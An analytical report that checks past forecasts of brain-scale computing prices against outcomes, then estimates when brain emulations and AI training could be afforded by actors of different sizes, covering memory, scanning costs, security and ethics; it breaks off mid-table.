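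*The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, each for a different innovation. The overall trend can therefore continue even as the curve for one technology flattens. Fitting a single S-curve to the whole trend assumes that no replacement technology will arrive, while extrapolating an exponential assumes that replacements will keep arriving in time to sustain it.

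### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of cheap brain-scale hardware are now old enough to check. The table converts each forecast's budget into 2025 dollars using US consumer price inflation, and shows how much computing it would buy at Epoch AI's average performance per dollar for chips sold at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that speed halves when the number of bits doubles. The figures for the two smallest budgets are notional because neither would buy a whole data-center chip.

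| Forecast | Operations per second expected | Budget in 2025 dollars | Bought at 16 bits | Bought at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030 | $2,000 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 around 2023 | $1,650 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^13 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, supercomputer trend | 10^18 for $1 million in 2019 | $1.55 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^16 |
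| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, ordinary computers | 10^18 for $1 million in 2042 | $1.55 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^16 |

Moravec made the most accurate price forecast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030. His target of 10^14 instructions per second at that price has already been met at 16-bit precision, and hardware is about a tenth short of it at 32-bit. The forecast held up partly because it was cautious. When he wrote, AI researchers typically had machines capable of 500 million instructions per second, and computer performance was doubling every year. At that pace, their machines would have reached 10^14 around 2015.

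Grace (2015) put the price of a billion FLOP/s at about $3, higher than the roughly $1 implied by extrapolating Moravec's graph. Graphics chips and lower-precision arithmetic have since closed the gap, but only for programs that can use them.

Kurzweil's forecast failed because he expected progress to keep accelerating. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

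**calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

The formula passes 10^16, his estimate for the brain, in 2023. At the end of 2025, the same money bought about a seventieth of that at 16-bit precision. The formula gives 10^17 for that date, over 700 times the real figure. Its doubling time shrinks from 1.1 years in 2005 to 0.9 in 2023. If we start from the formula's value for 2005, the real doubling time since then has been about 1.8 years.

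Kurzweil also gave other dates. According to a list in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes a more cautious passage from the book, in which $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. That is still possible, but prices would have to halve roughly every nine months from now.

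Actual progress has fallen between the two trends behind Sandberg and Bostrom's dates. The supercomputer trend was too optimistic, since $1 million in 2007 dollars bought only about a seventh of 10^18 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The roadmap counted the 64-bit operations that supercomputers use, and by that standard the shortfall is nearly 30-fold or worse. The trend for ordinary computers was too pessimistic. Its formula implies that $1 million would buy about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s by now, but the real figure is 60 times higher at 16 bits and perhaps 15 times higher at 64. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this in 2008, when they noted that graphics chips might improve the figures by several orders of magnitude if brain models could use them.

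Bostrom's earlier forecast, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was for the world's best supercomputers, whatever they cost. He expected them to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 by 2005. Supercomputers also passed 10^17 within his window, and El Capitan runs at 17 times that speed. But the top speed, which doubled about every 13 months from the end of 1997 to late 2005, doubled only about every 19 months from then until 2026. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond 15 years, and in a 2000 postscript he added that forecasters should track what a fixed sum of money buys.

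### The larger errors: memory and the brain

All of these forecasters expected memory to keep up with processing, but it didn't. Moravec thought a brain needed 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, and assumed that computers would continue to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. At the October 2026 price of about $18 per gigabyte, his budget of $1,000, or $2,000 in today's money, buys about 110 gigabytes of desktop memory. He was roughly right about processing but too optimistic about memory by a factor of 900. Bostrom also expected memory to keep up, so he set it aside and concluded that speed was the critical parameter.

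The 2008 roadmap projected that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes of memory in 2019, enough for its model of spiking neurons. The same money now buys about 84 terabytes of desktop memory, or 21 terabytes in large server modules. The AI boom explains only part of the shortfall. At May 2025 prices, before the steepest increases, $1 million would have bought about 760 terabytes of desktop memory, about a tenth of the roadmap's projection for 2019.

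No machine has reproduced a brain, so estimates of how much computing one needs can't yet be tested. But comparing them with later estimates changes the assessment of both $1,000 forecasts. If Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, Kurzweil overestimated the requirement tenfold, and his forecast falls short by only a factor of seven at 16-bit precision. Moravec's price forecast was good, but he underestimated the requirement tenfold, so $2,000 would not buy enough computing until about 2031 if computing per dollar doubles every 2.2 years.

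The compute estimates have also shifted by more than prices have strayed from forecasts. Moravec's 10^14 and the 10^19 that Zanichelli and colleagues give for an emulation differ by 17 doublings, or 37 years at the same pace. Kurzweil's price forecast, the least accurate for processing in the table, was off by the equivalent of about 13 years. Part of the shift in the estimates comes from requiring more biological detail. In 2005 Bostrom noted that the Blue Brain project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer running at 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and that simulating the whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Scaling the project's figures to the 10^11 neurons he had assumed in 1998 gives ten times that amount.

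### When $1 million would be enough

The table applies the affordability formula to the requirements for simulation, starting from the 8.75 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second that $1 million could buy at the end of 2025. The calculation uses the chips' peak speed and includes only the price of the chips.

| Operations per second | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
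| 10^18 (spiking neurons, 2008 roadmap) | 2031 (6 years) | 2033 (8 years) | 2043 (18 years) |
| 10^19 (human brain emulation, 2025 report) | 2037 (12 years) | 2041 (15 years) | 2060 (34 years) |
| 10^22 (electrophysiology, 2008 roadmap) | 2054 (29 years) | 2062 (37 years) | 2110 (84 years) |

The five-year column assumes that speed per dollar doubles every five years, which is the pace for 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit speed of the best Nvidia chips grew by 41.2% a year, but their prices also rose, so speed per dollar grew by only 15% a year. This column applies to programs that need 64-bit precision, which would also start from a lower speed per dollar. It also applies if spending on AI chips levels off and Wright's law holds, because under that law costs fall as cumulative production grows.

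A laboratory with $100,000 can first afford 10^18 FLOP/s when the firm with $1 million can first afford 10^19. A person with $1,000 can first afford Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s between 2031 and 2043, when $1 million first buys 10^18.

Buying complete racks instead of bare chips adds one to four years to each date. A program that sustains only 1% of peak speed adds 11, 15 or 33 years, depending on the doubling time. But a researcher with $1 million could already buy enough speed to simulate a brain's spiking neurons 12 times slower than a living brain, if the program ran at peak speed.

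Farmer and Lafond's model converts the middle column into probabilities. With correlated shocks, there is about a 70% chance that $1 million will buy 10^18 operations per second by the end of 2035, and about a 95% chance by the end of 2045. For 10^22, the chance by 2045 is about 1%. These odds assume that the 18-year Nvidia trend is a fair guide. No one has tested the model on forecasts more than 20 years ahead, so it can't give reliable odds for 2062 or 2110.

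Memory will probably delay even the simplest simulation. CerebroSim, the largest recent brain simulation, needed about 2.65 petabytes, which costs $197 million as server modules. The roadmap's figures imply a price of about $40 per gigabyte in 2007, and desktop memory cost about $2 per gigabyte in May 2025. After inflation, memory per dollar doubled about every 3.7 years. At that pace, $1 million would buy 2.65 petabytes around 2055. If prices first fell to a sixth of their current level, roughly undoing the increase from the AI boom, the date would be about 2045. Both dates are later than the date for 10^18 operations per second in every column. Using the fast memory on AI chips wouldn't help, because its capacity per dollar on the best Nvidia chips grew by less than 6% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling about every 12 years. Recreating random synapses from a seed instead of storing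 them would bring the date forward, but that doesn't work for a model that learns.

For electrophysiology, the price trend may reach a physical limit before the hardware becomes affordable to small actors. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps hardware at 10^23 operations per year per dollar of its price. The cap is based on an estimate of the most 4-bit operations that conventional chips could ever perform per joule, and it assumes very cheap electricity. That is 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second per dollar, so hardware for 10^22 operations per second would always cost at least about $3 million, and more at higher precision. If operations per dollar double every 1.7 years, they would reach the cap around 2051.

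That cap is a rough estimate. The energy figure alone has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, which is large enough that $1 million might still buy 10^22 FLOP/s. But other limits could stop the price trend sooner. According to a 2004 study cited in the 2008 roadmap, 5 to 8 trillion FLOP/s was achievable for each dollar spent per year, counting electricity and a share of the purchase price. At that rate, $1 million a year would eventually pay for several times the computing needed to simulate a brain's spiking neurons, but less than a thousandth of what its electrophysiology would require.

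## Who could run brain emulations if hardware is no longer the obstacle

A human brain emulation needs a computer to run on, a scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. How many people can run one at first depends largely on which of these arrives last. If the computer arrives last, the first emulation will run on the biggest machine any project can afford, and everyone with less money will have to wait for prices to fall. If the scan or the neuroscience arrives last, computers may already be cheap enough for many people to run copies of the first emulation. This situation, where far more computing power is available than a new kind of software needs when it first works, is called a hardware overhang.

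### Sandberg's model of what arrives last

Sandberg's 2014 model gives rough odds for these cases, based on 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario has a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future price curve for computing, and a level of biological detail that determines the computing speed required. The level of detail is usually within a step or so of electrophysiology on the roadmap's scale. The hardware is ready once the required speed fits within the budget. Serious scanning research begins within 30 years and succeeds after about ten more, with a standard deviation of ten years. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but the time it takes has a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

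Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical prices.

| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% of all scenarios | 51% of all scenarios |

Hardware is the obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios with the first dataset and 67% with the second, if we include the scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. The middle three rows seem to show a larger difference between the datasets, but they appear to cover only the scenarios in which emulation succeeds.

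Sandberg also calculated what he called overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when the first one works. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price would start to compete economically with a human worker. When hardware arrives last, overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1, because the first project spends between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, overshoot is most often below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in a quarter of cases and 10^16 in a tenth.

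The largest overshoots are not believable. If conventional hardware reached the limit set in the GATE model, $1 million would pay for about 3,200 emulations at the roadmap's estimate of the computing needed to model spiking neurons, but only a third of one at its estimate for electrophysiology. Sandberg himself wrote that it was unclear how plausible the extreme scenarios were.

### Which of the model's inputs have dated

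Sandberg said that the results mostly reflect his own guesses. The weakest guess is how long the neuroscience will take, since researchers can't compare the problem with similar ones until they know what kind of problem it is. The dates also assume that the problem can be solved.

His budget range now looks too low. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.2 years, a project with $1 billion could afford the 10^22 operations per second that the roadmap estimates for an emulation at the electrophysiology level around 2041, compared with 2062 for a project with $1 million. A government willing to spend $114 billion could buy enough chips today. Larger budgets make hardware less likely to be the last requirement met, but they also mean the first emulation could appear when almost nobody else can afford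 one. An emulation that first runs on $100 billion of hardware has an overshoot of 0.00001, far below the model's minimum.

Sandberg also assumed that memory would be sufficient many years before processing speed. The memory limits that Zanichelli and colleagues describe suggest the opposite, and $1 million should buy enough processing speed to emulate spiking neurons more than a decade before it buys enough memory.

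The model's most important omission is the cost of scanning, which is unlimited and free in every scenario.

### What a human scan would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The most expensive data may be the connectome, a map of every neuron's connections. To make one, researchers slice and image a preserved brain, and software traces the neurons through the images. People then correct the software's mistakes, which can take 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron.

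The table multiplies several costs per neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Cost for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First roundworm connectome, 1986 | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Mice and other rodents today, corrections only | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent fruit fly and zebrafish projects | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
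| $0.01 | Needed for a human connectome costing about $1 billion | $860 million |

Between 1986 and the recent projects, the cost per neuron halved about every five years. At that pace, the fall from $100 to $1 would take about 35 more years, so the projection for 2030 depends on automating the corrections. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts the human work of correction about 80-fold, according to Schons, and the nonprofit E11 Bio labels neurons with protein "barcodes" that make them easier to tell apart. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue so that its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes.

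These advances have lowered the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which put the imaging for a mouse connectome at $200–300 million and the corrections at $7–21 billion. He now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough, though nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

One estimate, made by multiplying estimates for a mouse brain by 1,000, is about $100 billion for the first human connectome, including the microscopes, and tens of billions for each later one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, also gives about $100 billion for electron microscopes. For expansion microscopy, it gives about $4 billion, which would pay for 16,000 microscopes working for a year. The lower figure assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing system with the sharper images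 of another that is 56 times slower.

Wiring alone doesn't reveal how each neuron behaves. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion measurements per second, but the best optical methods record about 20 million. Schons expects researchers to infer much of the missing activity from the structure and molecules of dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative. In his memo, he also estimates the cost of experiments to find out how neurons change as they learn. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

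However cheap computing becomes, a small actor could run a human brain emulation only by getting the file from someone else, because an emulation is too expensive to create. In Zanichelli and colleagues' list of possible projects, $1 million pays for prototypes of recording tools or for better tracing software. A first mouse connectome falls in the $100 million category, and a human emulation needs more than $10 billion and a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

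### The first emulation and the next copy

Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later.

A copy of a brain emulation would cost very little to make. At the memo's estimate of 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, the wiring of one brain would fill about 2 petabytes. Storing it would cost around $43,000 a month at the memo's cloud price of $20 per terabyte, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 20 days.

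Running the copy is much more expensive. The memo estimates that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly for their memory, and could run at up to five times the speed of a living brain. Its central estimate of 20,000 chips seems low, because they would hold only 1.6 petabytes and the memo puts the data for a running emulation at 3 to 5 petabytes. Holding that much data would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips, unless programmers can remove some of the synapses. At late November 2026 rents, 10,000 chips cost about $30,000 an hour and 62,500 cost about $184,000. A firm with $1 million could run its copy for between about five hours and a day and a half.

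Complete servers with 20,000 H100s would cost about $1 billion, so if a finished emulation file appeared tomorrow, its overshoot would be about 0.001. This is the lowest value in Sandberg's model, even though hardware would not have been the last requirement to be met.

The table shows how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run, depending on when the first one works. The middle column assumes spiking neurons and 2.65 petabytes of ordinary memory per emulation. Memory per dollar doubles every 3.7 years, and the higher figures assume that memory prices first fall back from their AI-boom levels. The last column assumes 10^22 operations per second, with computing per dollar doubling every 2.2 years until it reaches GATE's cap.

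| First working emulation | Spiking neurons | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.0002 |
| 2048 (Schons's optimistic date) | 0.3 to 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 2068 (20 years later) | 11 to 74 | 0.3 |
| 2098 (50 years later) | about 3,000 | 0.3 |

If spiking neurons are detailed enough, a small firm could first afford a copy around Schons's optimistic date. With a 20-year delay, a laboratory with $100,000 could afford one, and by 2098 so could a person with $1,000. If an emulation needs full electrophysiology, small actors may never be able to afford the hardware to run one in real time, though they could run one slowly if they had enough memory. The later rows are only illustrations, because they extend price trends much further than anyone has tested them.

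Cheap copies would not give everyone an emulation of themselves. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person. Copying a specific person would take a new scan, which he estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Would the change be sudden?

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument by Moravec and others that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would arrive within decades, and that human-level AI would follow within about 20 years. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the work, Sandberg doubts that AI would follow so soon. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence. He suggests that some ideas can only come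 one after another, so ten times as many researchers don't find them ten times as fast.

If missing ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for them, so once they succeed, they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first working system uses nearly all the computing its owner can afford, and the number of copies grows only as fast as the supply of chips. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would probably bring gradual change and a late one abrupt change. Sandberg applied the same reasoning to emulation, in case neuroscience turns out to be the bottleneck.

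The argument is sound about the direction of the effect, and the table above shows the same pattern. The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on how much hardware prices fall during the wait.

Extra hardware may also increase the number of emulations more than their speed. Salamon (2011) argued that if software arrives last, there may be enough hardware to run AI far faster than a human thinks. For emulations, the speed limit with current technology is much lower, according to the memo, because the chips have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. A rich owner could therefore run thousands of emulations at once more easily than one emulation at a thousand times human speed.

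Better software could also sharply reduce the computing an emulation needs. The first working emulation may include far more detail than necessary, and its owners could strip it down. If it first ran at 10^22 operations per second and 10^18 proved to be enough, the processing requirement would fall 10,000-fold without any improvement in chips. That reduction could happen within a few years, and it would equal 29 years of hardware progress at 2.2 years per doubling.

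How much warning the world gets also depends on which requirement for brain emulation is met last. Sandberg expected plenty of warning if hardware came last, because researchers would emulate smaller animals first while a human brain remained too expensive. If neuroscience came last, people might stop watching a field that seemed stuck and then be surprised. A scanning project with 16,000 microscopes and over a thousand laboratory workers would be hard to hide, which makes complete surprise less likely. Once researchers had stored a scan, though, a small group could supply the final insight.

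### Competition between owners

Sandberg worried that an abrupt breakthrough would give the leader a large advantage and tempt competitors to neglect safety. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If emulation arrived in 2035 at current prices, there would be few owners and few copies, and governments could keep track of both. But only states and very large companies would control the technology.

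Waiting until hardware is cheap would let small actors run emulations, but large owners would still have far more copies, and those copies may cooperate unusually well. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could override human values, but they might also help solve global coordination problems. Neither outcome is certain, since copies of one person start with the same aims but then have different experiences.

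Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. High scanning costs weaken this idea. If each scan costs tens of billions of dollars, the world may have only a handful of scans by the time one works, and most emulations would be copies of the same few brains.

### Stolen files and stolen computing time

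According to Eckersley and Sandberg, the danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilize relations between states if that time is easy to steal. A thief could then run many emulations without paying for hardware, so budgets would no longer limit who can run them.

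The hardware requirement offers some protection at first against hackers running stolen emulations. An emulation running in real time needs thousands of chips that exchange data every fraction of a millisecond, so a hacker couldn't spread one across hijacked home computers. They would have to take over a large part of a data center long enough to do something useful, and the data center's owner would probably notice. This protection disappears once a single rack can run an emulation.

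The file is vulnerable to theft from the beginning, because a thief could keep it until hardware became cheap. A 2-petabyte transfer is large enough to detect, but an employee could carry the file out on drives. A stolen file would save a small actor tens of billions of dollars in research.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that openly sharing emulation technology would make it safer if computers can be secured, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. They lean toward open research and open-source software over secrecy. Publishing the methods gives others less than publishing a working emulation would, because they would still have to pay to scan a brain.

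### How owners might treat emulated minds

An emulation that behaves like a person might also be able to suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, says the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes treating them by analogy with real animals. Under this proposal, a researcher who would give a real mouse painkillers during an experiment should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse.

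Small actors will run insect emulations long before they can run human ones, because one graphics chip can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. If emulated insects matter morally, many people can already mistreat them.

Much of any suffering could occur during development. The memo's author notes that small errors in the model could leave the emulation in a state like drunkenness or insanity. Training a simpler neural network to imitate an emulation more cheaply might also require running the original through years of experience to produce the training data. Cheaper hardware could add to the suffering by letting owners run more tests.

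### Whether advanced AI arrives first

All of these consequences would follow only if people wanted to run emulations in large numbers. The memo's author doubts they would, because he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, to arrive first. He thinks AGI will come within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for emulation is the late 2040s.

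An emulation would then cost far more than a human worker. At the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour, running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human work, depending on its speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. To match that, the cost of an emulation running at human speed would have to fall 200-fold, which would take about 17 years if it fell as fast as the price of computing, 28 years if it fell as fast as the price of ordinary memory, and over 90 years if it fell only as fast as the price of the fast memory on AI chips.

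The same 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo therefore predicts demand for emulations only in work that specifically requires a human mind. This weakens the case that emulation would cause sudden economic change, but someone could still misuse or mistreat emulations even if they were unprofitable.

AGI could also make brain emulation possible sooner. According to the memo, it would remove most of the intellectual work but not the physical steps. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and researchers would have to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates that emulation would take at least six months after AGI arrives, and more likely over a year. Schons is more skeptical that AI can speed up the whole process, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them constrained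 by chemistry and physics.

If the memo is right, brain emulations could arrive in the 2030s, when the hardware to run one would still cost millions of dollars or more. Faster progress in neuroscience would then mean that fewer actors could afford one, at least at first. AI might speed up chip design too, but memory factories take time to build.

### Simulating many minds at once

The largest proposed use of brain-scale computing is to simulate whole populations. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom estimated that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. These figures are total operations, not operations per second, so the cost depends on how long the computer runs.

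Performing 10^33 operations over five years requires about 6.3 × 10^24 operations per second. At average prices from the end of 2025, enough AI chips to reach that speed would cost about $72 trillion, well over half of the world's annual economic output. Performing 10^36 operations, the upper figure, in the same time would cost 1,000 times as much. These prices cover only the chips and assume they run at peak speed. At the efficiency of Nvidia's B300, the chips for the lower figure would also draw about 3.2 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the world now generates.

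Bostrom assumed 100 billion people who live 50 years each, with brains that each perform 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10^34 to 1.6 × 10^37 operations, 16 times his rounded figures, which raises the low-end price to about $1,100 trillion. The difference hardly matters to his argument, because he had in mind a far more advanced civilization with a computer the size of a planet. At GATE's cap, the chips for 10^33 operations in five years would still cost about $2 billion, and the chips for 1.6 × 10^34 would cost about $32 billion.

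A small actor could afford a much smaller population. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought chips with enough peak speed for about 875 minds at 10^14 operations per second each, or 87 at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15.

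## Matching human abilities without simulating a brain

Chips with the processing power of many brains are useful only with the right software, and developers have built some of that software without copying the brain. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Its units have little more in common with neurons than adding up weighted inputs. Such models now answer graduate-level science questions, solve competition mathematics problems and fix bugs in real software.

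This changes the affordability formula. For a simulation, biology largely fixes C, the amount of computation needed. For AI, C also depends on algorithms, the methods that developers use to build and train a program, and it falls as they improve. If C halves every H years while price-performance doubles every T years, the wait becomes:

**wait in years = log2(C / (B × M)) / (1/T + 1/H)**

### Training a model and running one

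An AI model needs computing power for both training and running. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and happens mostly before release. Running the model takes much less computation for each answer, but continues for as long as people use it.

Researchers measure training in total operations, or FLOP, rather than operations per second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, would need about 3,200 years to complete a large training run of 10^26 operations.

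The table assumes that H100 chips rent for $2.95 an hour and sustain a third of their peak speed, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10^17 operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The other comparisons use figures from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

| Training budget | Operations | Comparison |
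|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4 × 10^20 | Four times AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| $100,000 | 4 × 10^22 | About an eighth of GPT-3 |
| $1 million | 4 × 10^23 | About 1.3 times GPT-3 |
| $25 million | 10^25 | The level that GPT-4 was the first to pass, in 2023 |
| $250 million | 10^26 | Ten times that level |

These sums cover one successful training run, but not failed runs, experiments, data or staff. A small actor can therefore train a specialized model or an outdated general one, but not one close to the frontier. Leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

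Running a leading model takes far less hardware. The 2026 memo on brain emulation implies 8 to 16 H100s per copy, which together rent for $24 to $47 an hour. A laboratory could rent them for weeks, and a small firm could buy an eight-chip server for about $400,000. Either would still need the model's parameters. If the developer keeps those private, outsiders can only pay for access to the developer's copies.

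### The falling price of a given score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly such access gets cheaper. The researchers collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and took the lowest available price for each model. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so the researchers multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They fitted the logarithm of the total cost as a function of the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score.

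Their main results cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Fall for downloadable models | The same, with hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
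| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

The interval for software repair is wide enough to include a price increase. The other two results support the headline range of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in these models' prices as technical progress and most of the remaining fall as shrinking profit margins. Dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a gain from algorithms of about threefold a year.

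They attribute only a 1.43-fold yearly fall to hardware, and even that is slightly too much. They use Rahman's figure of a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, but treat it as a 30% cut in the cost of a computation. The correct cut is 23%, or 1.3-fold. Correcting this puts the algorithmic gain at about 3.5-fold. With either hardware figure, hardware accounts for about a fifth or less of the total fall, measured in doublings.

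The gain depends on choosing the right model. Across all downloadable models, including poor-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty interval includes a price increase. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the top group of scores and 1.7-fold for the bottom group.

Across the models in the dataset, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and generate much more text while they reason. Some software-repair runs now cost thousands of dollars. The cost of running the top-scoring model at any given time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA, the best models improved 48% faster than models at a constant price. The difference was only 12% for software repair and 14% for mathematics, so someone with a fixed budget falls behind the best models more slowly on those tasks.

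### How much progress comes from algorithms

Training has become more efficient too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. Multiplying the training computation by *e* (about 2.7) raised a model's score by 0.168 points on average. Among models at the frontier, scores rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what larger training runs explained. Dividing one by the other shows how much less computation a given score needs after a year:

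**yearly fall in training computation = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold**

At that rate the requirement halves about every four and a half months. But the estimate could be anywhere from 1-fold, which would mean no progress, to 50-fold, mainly because the benefit of extra computation differs among the three Llama families. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that algorithms save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to check.

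By the same figures, algorithms account for roughly 54% of frontier models' yearly gain, or 0.297 of 0.55 points. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points for algorithms, which would put the share between 18% and 91%.

Disclosures from the AI company Anthropic in December 2026 point toward the upper half of that range. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took under 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that his co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training computation and that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms. Similarly,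 in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation in pretraining, the first stage of training, than the model before it.

Some of these gains come from reinforcement learning, a training stage after pretraining in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on this stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital.

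### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one measure, the performance that a dollar of training buys. Training a program to recognize images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Improvements like this let more people reach a given level of performance, which the researchers call the access effect. They also let everyone reach a higher level for the same money, which the researchers call the performance effect. The richest developers gain from the performance effect first, because they are already at the frontier.

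If a new ability costs $1 billion to train today, the cost must fall 1,000-fold before a small firm with $1 million can afford it, and a millionfold before a person with $1,000 can.

| Yearly improvement | Small firm's wait | Person's wait |
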